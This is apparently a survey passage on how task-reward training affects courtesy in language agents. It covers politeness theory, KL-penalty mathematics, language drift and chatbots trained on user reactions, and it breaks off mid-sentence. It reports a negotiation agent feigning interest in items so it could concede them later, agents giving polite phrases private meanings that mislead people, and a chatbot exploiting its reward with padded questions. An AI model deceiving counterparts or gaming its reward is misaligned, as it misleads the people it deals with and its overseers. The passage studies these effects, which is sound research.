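# Do Language Agents Stay Courteous When They Are Trained on Task Reward?

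## Courtesy in language models and how reward training acts on it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A language agent is such a model used for a task in which its messages have consequences, such as negotiating a price, arranging a meeting or solving someone's problem. These agents show a kind of courtesy by thanking people, apologising, softening refusals, admitting doubt and asking whether they have understood. They learned these habits from human writing and from later training as assistants.

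Developers now often add a further round of training, in which a program scores each attempt by its outcome and high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score, called a task reward, may be the price a buying agent paid or whether an answer to a mathematics problem was right. It doesn't measure courtesy, so its effect on courtesy is hard to predict. Courtesy might survive because the score doesn't penalize it, disappear because it doesn't raise the score, or grow if people concede more to a polite agent. The underlying question is whether the model's courtesy was a style of wording or part of a wider tendency to treat others well.

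### Four things that "polite" can mean

An agent buying a used bicycle for its user might write to the seller: "Thanks for getting back to me so quickly. I think the frame is probably from 2019. Just to check, does the price include the lock? I can go up to $110." Each sentence serves a different purpose, though a casual reader would call the whole message polite. Training can change one kind of sentence without changing the others.

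The thanks are courtesy, which is wording that protects or supports the other party. Apologies, compliments and softened refusals are also courtesy. "Probably" is a hedge, which marks a claim as uncertain. The question about the lock is a grounding act, a turn that checks or confirms shared understanding, as "got it" also does. The higher offer is accommodation, which means conceding on substance.

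People most often confuse courtesy with accommodation. "Thank you so much, but I'm afraid I can't go above $90" is courteous but not accommodating, while "Fine, $110" accommodates the seller without being courteous. The difference matters for an agent that represents somebody. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models routinely abandon a contested position after limited resistance, which is pleasant for the seller but bad for the user. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model (4 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers) on bargaining and scheduling tasks. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training. It became much firmer, but these percentages don't measure courtesy, because a low opening bid can come with or without a thank-you.

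Hedges are harder to separate from courtesy, because the same words can express either. A speaker who says "I'm not sure that's right" may be in doubt, or may know the other person is wrong and want to spare their feelings. An experimenter who counts words like "perhaps" will therefore count some of both. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to compare the wording with what the speaker knows, which for a model means checking how often its answers are right.

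### Politeness and cooperation in linguistics

Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, ask why speakers of unrelated languages soften their speech in such similar ways, drawing mainly on Tamil, the Mayan language Tzeltal, and English. They base their explanation on "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, which criticism threatens. Negative face is the wish to be free of imposition, which requests threaten. Speakers choose wording that limits the damage. Positive politeness affirms the hearer through compliments and signs of interest, while negative politeness reduces the imposition through apologies, indirect requests and hedges. The theory therefore counts hedges as politeness, but for language models they need to be treated separately, because a reward for correct answers may affect expressed doubt in a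 way that it does not affect thanks. However, Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, points out that the field has no uniform definition of politeness, and discusses it both as a strategic device and as a marker of social relations.

In the study of language, "cooperation" has a technical sense that is easily confused with kindness. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute whatever its accepted purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and listed maxims under it: give as much information as the exchange needs, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He mentions "Be polite" only as an example of another kind of maxim, which is social or moral. Grice also allows that the parties' ultimate aims may conflict.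 Two people who mend a car together are cooperating even though each may plan to drive off and strand the other. Davies (2000), in *Grice's Cooperative Principle*, uses the name "cooperation drift" for the slide from this notion to the everyday one, and warns against it with a real exchange. At a department party, someone asked a newly hired poet what sort of poetry the poet wrote, and got the aggressive reply "Name me six poets." The reply is hostile, but its meaning is still clear (you know nothing about poetry, so don't ask), and Grice's principle is meant to explain only why the meaning is clear.

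Grounding acts, such as asking clarifying questions, are a form of cooperation in Grice's sense. A ruthless negotiator needs to know which bicycle is on offer as much as a kind one does, so the fact that a model still asks such questions after reward training does not show that it has good will.

Language models already have politeness habits that resemble human ones before reward training, though with a bias. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave people and models the same scenes, taken from earlier work on a mathematical model of polite speech, in which one character comments on another's performance. When the performance was poor and the speaker wanted to be both kind and informative, the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad", as people did. On this test at least, most of the pattern comes from human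 text, and assistant training adds little. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-70B had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human choices, against 0.73 for the assistant-trained version, and for Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 0.65 and 0.66.

When people and models wrote freely, human judges preferred the models' wording in 66% of comparisons. But the models relied on negative politeness even in happy scenes where people would build rapport, and in the multiple-choice test they sometimes kept soft wording when the speaker's goal was simply to inform. Some of the softening that models lose under reward training may therefore be excess.

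### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of human text, including thanks and apologies. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses, typically those of a helpful assistant. The training target is the exact wording of the examples, so the model also learns any courtesy they contain.

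Preference training uses judgements of which response is better. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual method. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, and penalize it for moving away from its starting point. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored higher than expected, with a limit on the size of each step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. Under either method, training can directly reward a response's manner, since the judges see the wording.

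Reinforcement learning on task reward uses the same method but takes the score from the task's outcome. A bargaining agent's reward might be the money it saved. A mathematics model might receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and researchers call training on such checkable outcomes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training can use PPO or a popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one prompt, compares each reward with the group's average, and shifts probability towards the responses that scored above it. If all the responses in a group score the same, the reward produces no update for that prompt. Nobody judges the wording, so courtesy can change only through its effect on the outcome or as a by-product of other changes.

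### The optimum under a KL penalty

The charge for moving away from the starting point makes it possible to calculate what should happen to courtesy. Developers call the starting point the reference model. They measure distance from it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take the responses that the trained model produces, and average the logarithm of the trained probability divided by the reference probability. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

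$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

The number β is the price of distance. This objective has an exact solution, which Korbak and colleagues derive:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r its reward, π_ref the reference model's probability and π* the probability after ideal training. Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained probability of a response is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

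The same solution applies to nearly every kind of training relevant here. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) gives it as the common basis of PPO and DPO. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), training on human preferences and training on correctness differ only in where r comes from.

Now take two versions of a message that differ only in courtesy. Write the formula for each and divide one by the other. Z cancels, which leaves

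$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{courteous})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{courteous})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain})}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{courteous}}-r_{\text{plain}}}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model uses each version half the time and β is 0.05. If both earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and courtesy stays at 50%. If the courteous version earns 0.1 less, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135, and courtesy falls to about 12%. If it earns 0.1 more, courtesy rises to about 88%. The starting habit matters as well, as a reference model that is courteous nine times in ten shows:

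| Reward of courteous version minus plain version | Courtesy after training, reference 50% | Courtesy after training, reference 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12% | 55% |
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| +0.1 | 88% | 99% |

So a courteous habit can survive a reward that works against it simply because the habit started out strong. The size of β, the penalty for moving away from the original model, matters just as much. With β at 0.5, the loss of 0.1 would lower courtesy only from 50% to 45%. With β at 0.01, it would leave about one courteous message in 22,000.

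Answers that are simply right or wrong need a separate calculation, because the exponential applies to complete responses. Suppose the reference model is courteous half the time, and 60% of its courteous answers and 66% of its plain ones are right. A right answer scores 1 whether or not it is courteous, so the formula multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, which is large enough to make the wrong ones negligible. Courteous answers then make up the same share as they did among the reference model's right answers, which is 60 parts in 126, or 48%. If instead every courteous message earned 0.06 less than an otherwise identical plain one, as a slightly worse price might cause, courtesy would fall to 23%. In theory, then, correctness rewards should have a fairly small effect on any style that does not spoil the answers.

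### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the end point for a perfectly flexible model with unlimited training. Actual runs stop earlier or end up elsewhere, and often the penalty is too weak to matter. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), one reason developers keep it weak is that a model held tightly to its reference cannot improve much. In the same analysis, a weak penalty pulls the model back toward its reference with real force only late in training, after the probability of the best responses has already shrunk exponentially. Some developers leave the penalty out. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal solution then puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Any division among tied responses satisfies the objective equally well, so the objective would neither discourage nor preserve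 courtesy that makes no difference to reward.

The penalty is also lopsided. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of training that has begun to over-optimize its reward, explains that the usual form of KL penalizes a model for producing text that the reference model would rarely produce, but not for neglecting text that the reference model would produce often. In the worked example, a model that drops the courteous version altogether doubles its use of the plain one and loses 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035 of reward. If it switched instead to an insult that the reference model would use once in a million messages, it would lose 0.05 × ln 1,000,000, or about 0.69. The penalty therefore guards against abuse much better than it guards against curtness.

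Even equal rewards can produce a winner. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that picks one outcome at a time. They showed that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where p is an outcome's current probability and a its advantage, that is, its reward minus the average reward. Say an agent closes its deal with a courteous message 50% of the time and with a plain one 30% of the time, and fails in the remaining 20%. Success pays 1 however the agent words it. The average reward is 0.8, so both successful versions have an advantage of 0.2. The rate is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, in favour of courtesy. The more common version gains on the other because it is more common, and the gain feeds on itself.

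Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and see the KL penalty as only counteracting it. But their equation also implies that the push weakens as failures become rare, because it depends on the advantage, which shrinks towards zero for every successful version. If the agent always completed a task, there would be no push.

Reward training also does not assign credit separately to each token. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains dialogue agents with PPO, rewards each finished utterance as a whole. Standard GRPO applies a single score to every token in a response. If a buyer writes "Thanks for your patience" and then names a shrewd price, a good deal makes both the thanks and the price more likely. This should even out over many samples, because thanks also appear in deals that go badly. With few samples it may not, and the self-reinforcing drift that Sinha and colleagues describe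 could then turn an accidental change in courtesy into a habit.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed one style become dominant during reinforcement learning. They pretrained small models from scratch, with 150 million or 1 billion parameters, so that they knew exactly what data each model had been trained on. The pretraining data included up to three collections of worked mathematics problems in different formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, while OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary sentences. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school-level word problems, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. Within one pass through the training questions, a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost exclusively in the TinyGSM format.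 Its accuracy on a single try rose most over the same period, while the chance that at least one of 64 tries was right had fallen slightly by the end.

Training usually converged on the most accurate format, but there were exceptions. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and converged on TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started from a similar mix, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy dropped. This is inconsistent with the KL optimum, which weights each format by its accuracy and so should have increased TinyGSM's share. At 1 billion parameters, training converged on ordinary sentences, which at the start had been the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM.

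A stronger KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, preserved some solutions in a second format and left single-try accuracy about the same. GRPO showed the same convergence as PPO, but its training was less stable. Expert iteration, which is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, produced only a mild shift.

The finding closest to courtesy concerns a formatting choice that doesn't affect whether the code gives the right answer. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptive note in its code, then settled on one during reinforcement learning. In the same way, a model could presumably drift toward always or never thanking and apologizing. The comparison is limited because these were very small models doing arithmetic. The formats also came from separate blocks of data, whereas courtesy is scattered through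 all sorts of human writing and may not change as a unit.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, before and after RLVR under two recipes: DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the more conservative SimpleRL. Each trained model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the researchers compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's at every position. There was almost no difference at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model changed far more positions. Where RLVR changed the probabilities, it mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. The new top-ranked token had been among the original model's top three in over 80% of these cases under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL.

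Those few positions accounted for the whole improvement. Meng and colleagues generated text with the original model but substituted the SimpleRL model's token where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from about 8% to about 25%. Making the reverse substitution at about 5% of tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy back to 8%.

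This is less reassuring for courtesy than the percentages suggest, because a thank-you can depend on a single token. Once a message begins with "Thanks", the next few words are largely predictable. The changes that Meng and colleagues measured were also largest at the beginning of a response, with a smaller rise at the end, and people put greetings and thanks in both places. The parallel is a guess, since the likely causes in mathematics are the choice of approach at the start and the format of the answer at the end. The reordering result supports a more hopeful guess, that a courtesy that disappears under RLVR probably remains among the model's next-best options and could be brought back by a prompt or a little further training.

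### Surface style or cooperative disposition

So far, this section has treated courtesy as a feature of text that a model produces with some probability, just as it produces quotation marks. On the surface-style reading, courtesy is only that. The model has learned which words accompany which situations, and those words have no particular connection with how it treats anyone. On the rival reading, courteous wording is one expression of a cooperative disposition, a stable tendency to act for the benefit of others that shows in choices as well as wording. Hua and colleagues come close to this view when they attribute unprompted disclosure and early concessions to the same dispositions that make an assistant pleasant.

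When courtesy has no effect on reward, it should mostly persist under both readings, apart from drift, so its persistence in that case is not evidence of good will. The two readings lead to different predictions when courtesy and reward conflict, and whether they conflict depends on the task.

If courtesy is a surface style, training should reduce it wherever it lowers the reward, by roughly the amount that the reward difference, the penalty and the starting habit imply. Training should also increase courtesy wherever it raises the reward, even in an agent that is exploiting the person it thanks. Wording and conduct should also easily change independently. For example, a trained buyer might stop conceding but keep every "thank you", or drop the thanks and still divide things fairly.

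If an agent's courtesy reflects a cooperative disposition, it should be more resistant to reward training, and the agent should give up some reward to remain considerate. If training does erode its courtesy, its conduct should also worsen, even in tasks it was not trained on. It should be less honest, share less, and help less when helping requires a sacrifice.

Two problems complicate the test. First, the KL penalty alone can make a habit resist the reward. In the table above, a 90% habit falls only to 55% under a reward that would cut a 50% habit to 12%. Courtesy is a sign of disposition only if it persists beyond what the penalty explains. Second, accommodation is ambiguous evidence when an agent represents someone. A buyer that concedes readily is generous to the seller with the user's money, and one that learns to hold firm may only have become more loyal to the user. An experiment has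 to record both wording and choices in a situation that the reward did not cover, because counting only thank-yous or only concessions would not distinguish these explanations.

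## Early dialogue agents: human language lost in self-play, politeness gained from human reactions

Researchers began training dialogue agents on rewards before they had large pretrained models to start from. Their agents were small recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text in order and updates a running summary of it. In one group of experiments, two agents talked to each other to complete a task, and their English deteriorated. In another, chatbots learned from how people had replied to earlier bots, and became more polite even though no part of the reward measured politeness.

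### Negotiating with a frozen partner

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues first trained a network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too readily. They then had it practise against a second network, rewarding it with the points it won. A simple policy gradient made messages more likely if they came from conversations that scored above the agent's running average.

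Points do not depend on good English, and when both networks learned at once, their messages diverged from human language. Lewis and colleagues therefore added two safeguards. They froze the partner, a model trained to imitate human negotiators, so the learner had to keep writing messages that the partner could respond to. They also followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on the human conversations. With these safeguards the drift was small. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on unseen human messages. Lewis and colleagues point out that some of that rise may reflect strategy, since a tougher negotiator has different things to say.

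The bargaining changed much more. The trained agent averaged 7.1 points to the imitation model's 4.2, but 4.3 to people's 5.0. It reached a deal in 67% of its conversations with people, compared with 77% for the imitation model. A version that also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing each message outscored people, 4.6 to 4.2, but reached a deal only 57% of the time. People often preferred zero points to giving in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand. Training had not prepared the agent for this, because its frozen partner agreed to a deal about 90% of the time.

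Lewis and colleagues did not count courteous phrases, but they describe a conversation in which only the hats had any value to the agent. It asked for the books as well, then gave them up as if making a concession, took all 10 of its points and closed with "Great! Thank you!" Thanking someone after deceiving them is consistent with the surface-style reading. The agent also often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, using the words of a grounding act to get its offer accepted. This frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had picked up a pattern in the human data, where "I agree" tends to come near the end and the partner rarely goes on bargaining.

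### The translation game

Bargaining has no correct wording to compare messages with, so it is hard to measure how far an agent's language has drifted. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, therefore used a translation game. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German. Lee and colleagues did not use the correct English in training, but they could check the messages against it. They scored both translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

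Policy-gradient training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5 and cut the English score from 27.2 to 12.4. One English message about an old man looking at a table omitted "man" and ended with "table" six times in a row, yet the partner still produced the German for "man". In one run, the first network used "punk" to mean a child in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned one.

The training also flattened the distribution of words, so the network used common words much less than people do in English. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because common words do little to distinguish one message from another. The network produced "to" in 22% of the cases where the human translation had it, compared with 62% for the best-protected network in the study. For nouns the gap was much smaller, 38% compared with 43%. Polite words may be lost for the same reason, since "please" gives a translator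 no information about what is in the picture.

Most of the improvement in German did not require drift. When Lee and colleagues trained only the second network and left the first one's English alone, the German score still improved by about three-quarters as much, reaching 22.4.

Lee and colleagues first tried to fix this by adding a language-model reward, which was the log-probability of the English message under a separate model of English text. This restored the English score to 21.6, but it preserved syntax better than meaning. The separate model did not have access to the French sentence, so it could reward only plausible English. In Lee and colleagues' example, a speaker who means "2 elephants and 1 lion" could earn this reward by saying "democracy is a political system". In practice the network overused frequent tokens, especially quotation marks, and dropped details such as the colour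 of a jacket.

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for messages that an image-matching model could connect with the right picture. The English score rose to 23.7, or to 26.2 when the language model was trained on captions, and they found no more cases like "punk". The German score also rose, to nearly 28, so the more human language was also more effective in this game.

The KL penalty described earlier is a better anchor than a separate language model because its reference model is conditioned on the prompt and assigns higher probability to messages that fit it. A language model without that context would assign high probability to "thank you" wherever the phrase is common, even if no one had done anything that called for thanks.

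### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, protected the English in the same game without using pictures or returning to the original human text. They adapted an idea from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech, so regular patterns are more likely to survive than quirks. Their procedure repeats five steps:

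1. Take a pretrained agent as the student, and copy it to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on the task for a limited number of steps, so that the teacher improves but has little time to drift.
3. Have the teacher write its most probable message for each of many training inputs.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps.
5. Hold the student fixed while its own partner adapts to it, then copy both to begin the next round.

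Ordinary reward training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its original level. In most rounds, a separate language model also assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's, which supports the idea that imitation filters out quirks.

Lu and colleagues compared this procedure with mixing in training on the original human data, as Lewis and colleagues had done. With the human data weighted heavily, the mixture scored 1.2 points higher on English but 3.6 points lower on German. When they stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary reward training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept improving, so the procedure had not removed the pressure to drift.

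This method would probably preserve courtesy less well than grammar. If a teacher dropped every "please", the change would be regular, and students copy regular changes most easily. After the first round, the procedure uses no human text that could reverse the change.

### Drift that leaves the sentences intact

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguished three forms of drift. They used a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker began as a captioning model.

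Structural drift damages fluency and grammar. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by a message's log-probability under a language model given only the text. Semantic drift detaches words from what they describe, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. They measured this with a model that was also given the picture. Pragmatic drift leaves the sentence fluent and true but gives it a private meaning. As a proxy for it, they used the gap between a speaker's success with its training partner and its success with people.

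Reward training without a KL penalty badly damaged the grammar of the speaker's messages. Their average log-probability fell from −8.6 to −442, and some repeated "camping" over and over. With the penalty, it fell only to −11.8. The penalty kept the sentences readable, but people who read them chose the right picture 69% of the time, down from 78% for the captioning model before reward training. Training the speaker with a frozen listener raised the figure to 75%.

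Lazaridou and colleagues got better results with a different design, which left the captioning model unchanged and used the reward only to learn which of 20 candidate captions to send. People then succeeded 86% of the time. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system for negotiating freight prices that separates language from decisions even further. Fixed rules calculate every price, and the language model, if the system uses one, only writes the messages.

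Pragmatic drift can occur even when people wrote every sentence the agents use. In one test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. When reward training also adjusted both agents' image-processing networks, the speaker's training partner picked the right picture 96% of the time, while people did so 88% of the time. One speaker chose "Mike has a hat" when this was true of both pictures, and its partner still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had given the caption an extra meaning, such as that the hat was yellow.

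A count of courteous phrases would miss this kind of change in meaning. Two bargaining agents that train together could learn to treat "I'm afraid that's my limit" as a signal that one more small offer will close the deal. The wording would still be polite, but a human buyer would believe the limit was real.

### Chatbots trained on people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) looked for a reward in ordinary conversation. They built more than 40 chatbots from film dialogue and Reddit posts, put them online, and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They then trained new bots offline, from these stored conversations rather than live ones.

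The reward combined several signs that a conversation was going well. Jaques and colleagues changed the mixture in a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020):

| What earned reward | Weight in 2019 | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment in the user's replies | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment improving during the conversation | 0.142 | none |
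| Laughter from the user | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Number of words the user typed | 0.148 | none |
| Length of the conversation | 0.120 | none |
| Similarity between the user's and the bot's messages | 0.138 | 0.30 (two measures) |
| Questions from the bot | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's own messages | none | 0.10 |
| Little repetition by the bot | none | 0.30 (two measures) |

The sentiment scores came from a program that predicts which emojis suit a text. The bot's reward for asking questions was half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

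Without a KL penalty, the 2019 bot exploited this reward by asking a question in every message and filling each one to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible English and its wording became more polite, supportive and cheerful, but its replies often fit the conversation poorly. When a user opened with "hey, what's up?", the penalized bot replied that it was glad to see them and "so happy that you're not alone".

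Jaques and colleagues noticed the change first and then wrote phrase lists to measure it. The politeness list has eight entries: "please", "thanks", "I'm sorry", "no worries", "may I", "if I may", "have a great day" and "if you don't mind". The supportive list includes "congrats", "you're right", "it will get better" and "you'll be fine", and the cheerful list includes "glad", "great", "happy" and "looking forward". In 2020 they added compliments such as "you're the best". The penalized bots used more of the polite, supportive and cheerful phrases than the unpenalized ones. The published comparison uses z-scores, which show how each bot compared with the others but not how many more of these phrases it used per message. Because the lists were written to capture a change already noticed, they were also likely to find it.

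The 2019 reward had no term for politeness, but it was not a pure task reward. Sentiment and laughter made up 44% of its weight, so the agent was rewarded in large part for pleasing the user. A person who has just been told "have a great day" is likely to reply warmly, and that reply earned reward.

Jaques and colleagues also trained bots on one signal at a time, which helps to show whether the sentiment terms were necessary. The bot rewarded only for users' laughter became the most supportive and cheerful. The bot rewarded only for the number of words users typed became very polite. Its reward ignores mood, so it is the closest to a neutral outcome. However, this bot was not especially good at getting people to type more. It may have learned politeness from a chance pattern in a small set of conversations, even if politeness has no real effect on how much people write.

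People liked the result less than one might expect from the phrase counts. In 2019, the 90 testers rated one penalized bot 3.5 out of 7 for empathy, compared with 2.6 for the basic unpenalized bot. The penalized bots also drew more positive reactions than the original model, which had no reward training, but their quality ratings were no better.

In 2020, the bots learned from 45,179 exchanges, and 80 new testers rated them lower than the original model. The version that drew the most positive reactions had a total rating of 11.3 out of 35, compared with 16.0 for the original. The largest gap was in diversity (2.3 against 4.1 out of 7), and Jaques and colleagues found that the trained bots repeated themselves more. Empathy was also lower (2.4 against 3.1), though the margins of error overlap. Of the eight bots trained on a single signal, the one rewarded for its own positive sentiment had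 the lowest total. Friendly phrases could apparently draw friendly replies even in conversations that people rated poorly.

### Politeness itself as the reward

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, rewarded politeness directly. They trained a classifier on requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange that people had rated as polite or rude. It was right on 85% of new Wikipedia requests and, when trained only on Wikipedia, on 70% of Stack Exchange requests. They then trained a network to continue film dialogue, rewarding each reply with the classifier's probability that it was polite, minus 0.5. Training therefore encouraged replies with a probability above 0.5 and discouraged those below it. The network also kept learning to predict the real film lines.

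On a five-point scale, human raters scored the network's replies 3.50 for politeness, compared with 3.11 for the ordinary dialogue model. Its quality score was also higher, at 3.54 against 3.42, but that difference was not statistically significant. When Niu and Bansal instead rewarded the network only for being more polite than its own most probable reply, the replies were worse. They suspect that this reward pushes the network towards a few generic, very polite lines.

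The researchers also controlled politeness without reinforcement learning. They labeled each training example with a number for its politeness, then set that number when generating replies. Raters gave the replies a politeness score of 3.70 at the highest setting and 1.19 at the lowest. In a network like this, courtesy is a property of the wording, and one number can raise or lower it. The network made no decisions that could help or harm anyone, so the experiment cannot show whether conduct would have changed with the wording.

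### Listener, reward and anchor

The experiments differ in who received the agent's messages, what earned reward, and what held the agent to human text.

| Experiment | Listener in training | Reward | Anchor to human text | Effect on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Frozen imitation of people | Points won | Frozen partner, human data in one update of five | Small drift |
| Lee and colleagues | Network that also learns | Correct German | None at first, then a language model and pictures | Broken English, mostly repaired by the anchors |
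| Lu and colleagues | Network that also learns | Correct German | Repeated imitation of a briefly trained copy | English preserved |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | Network that also learns, or a frozen one | Right picture chosen | None, a KL penalty, or an unchanged captioning model | From gibberish to clear captions |
| Jaques and colleagues (2019) | People, in stored conversations | Mainly users' reactions | KL penalty | More polite and cheerful |
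| Niu and Bansal | None | Politeness score | Continued training on film dialogue | More polite |

The type of listener helps to explain why some agents lost their English while others became more polite. A partner network that learns alongside the speaker can adapt to "punk" for "child", and it translates no better when the speaker says "please". A person finds garbled messages hard to follow and often answers a kind remark with another, so both clarity and courtesy can increase the agent's reward when its listeners are people.

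Jaques and colleagues' chatbot learned politeness from human replies only when training included a KL penalty. Without the penalty, a chatbot trained on the same replies produced nonsense. The penalty kept the polite chatbot to phrases that people might use, and the reward then favoured the friendlier ones. This fits the KL formula, in which training reweights what the reference model already writes, and the surface-style prediction that courtesy grows wherever it raises the reward.

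The comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because the experiments changed several at once. None of them trained negotiators to score points with real people as partners. Such an experiment would show whether having human listeners keeps agents courteous when the reward doesn't depend on how those listeners feel.

### Starting from large pretrained models

Today's agents usually start from a large pretrained model that already writes fluent, courteous English, but the anchors are much the same as before. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller trains against a frozen language model that plays the buyer, with a KL penalty of 0.04. This penalty is a fairly weak anchor for courtesy. By the formula given earlier, a habit that appeared in half of messages and lowered reward by 0.1 would fall to about 8% of messages.

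Early agents often lost their grammar when trained on reward, but with fluent models, reward can also change rhetoric. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter negotiator moved from naive bargaining to sophisticated verbal persuasion during training on economic reward alone.

Large models still drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that they drift more under RLVR than under supervised fine-tuning when the task is new to them. Copies of one model trained with different random seeds also became harder for each other to understand. Meng and colleagues found that RLVR changed few tokens in competition mathematics, perhaps because the original model could already solve some of the problems and training mostly had to make its better attempts more likely. Courtesy may therefore be most likely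 to survive training on tasks that a model already does fairly well. However, the 2026 paper mainly concerns private reasoning, which could become hard to read while the model's messages to people stayed polite.

The same work proves that limiting drift under RLVR also limits the expected reward. This is consistent with the translation game, where the anchored networks got higher rewards, because training rarely reaches the best achievable score. A constraint can lower that best score and still help training find a better solution.

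## Bargaining agents rewarded only for the deal they get

An agent that bargains for its user has to refuse offers and ask for better ones, and people usually soften their wording when they do this. Hua and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how rewarding only the deal affects this softening, because they counted polite and firm messages before and after training. Their training framework, SocialRL, starts from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter assistant model, and covers six kinds of negotiation.

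Two of the tasks involve dividing goods. In Deal-or-No-Deal, a game Lewis and colleagues used in 2017, the goods are books, hats and balls. In CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. In Craigslist and Marketplace, the agent haggles over a price. In Job Interview, it negotiates five terms of an employment contract, and in Calendar, the time of a meeting. Hua and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task.

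### How SocialRL scores a deal

The agent exchanges messages and offers with an opponent until they agree, one of them walks away or time runs out. It then receives a single score between 0 and 1. In the price tasks, a buyer's score is

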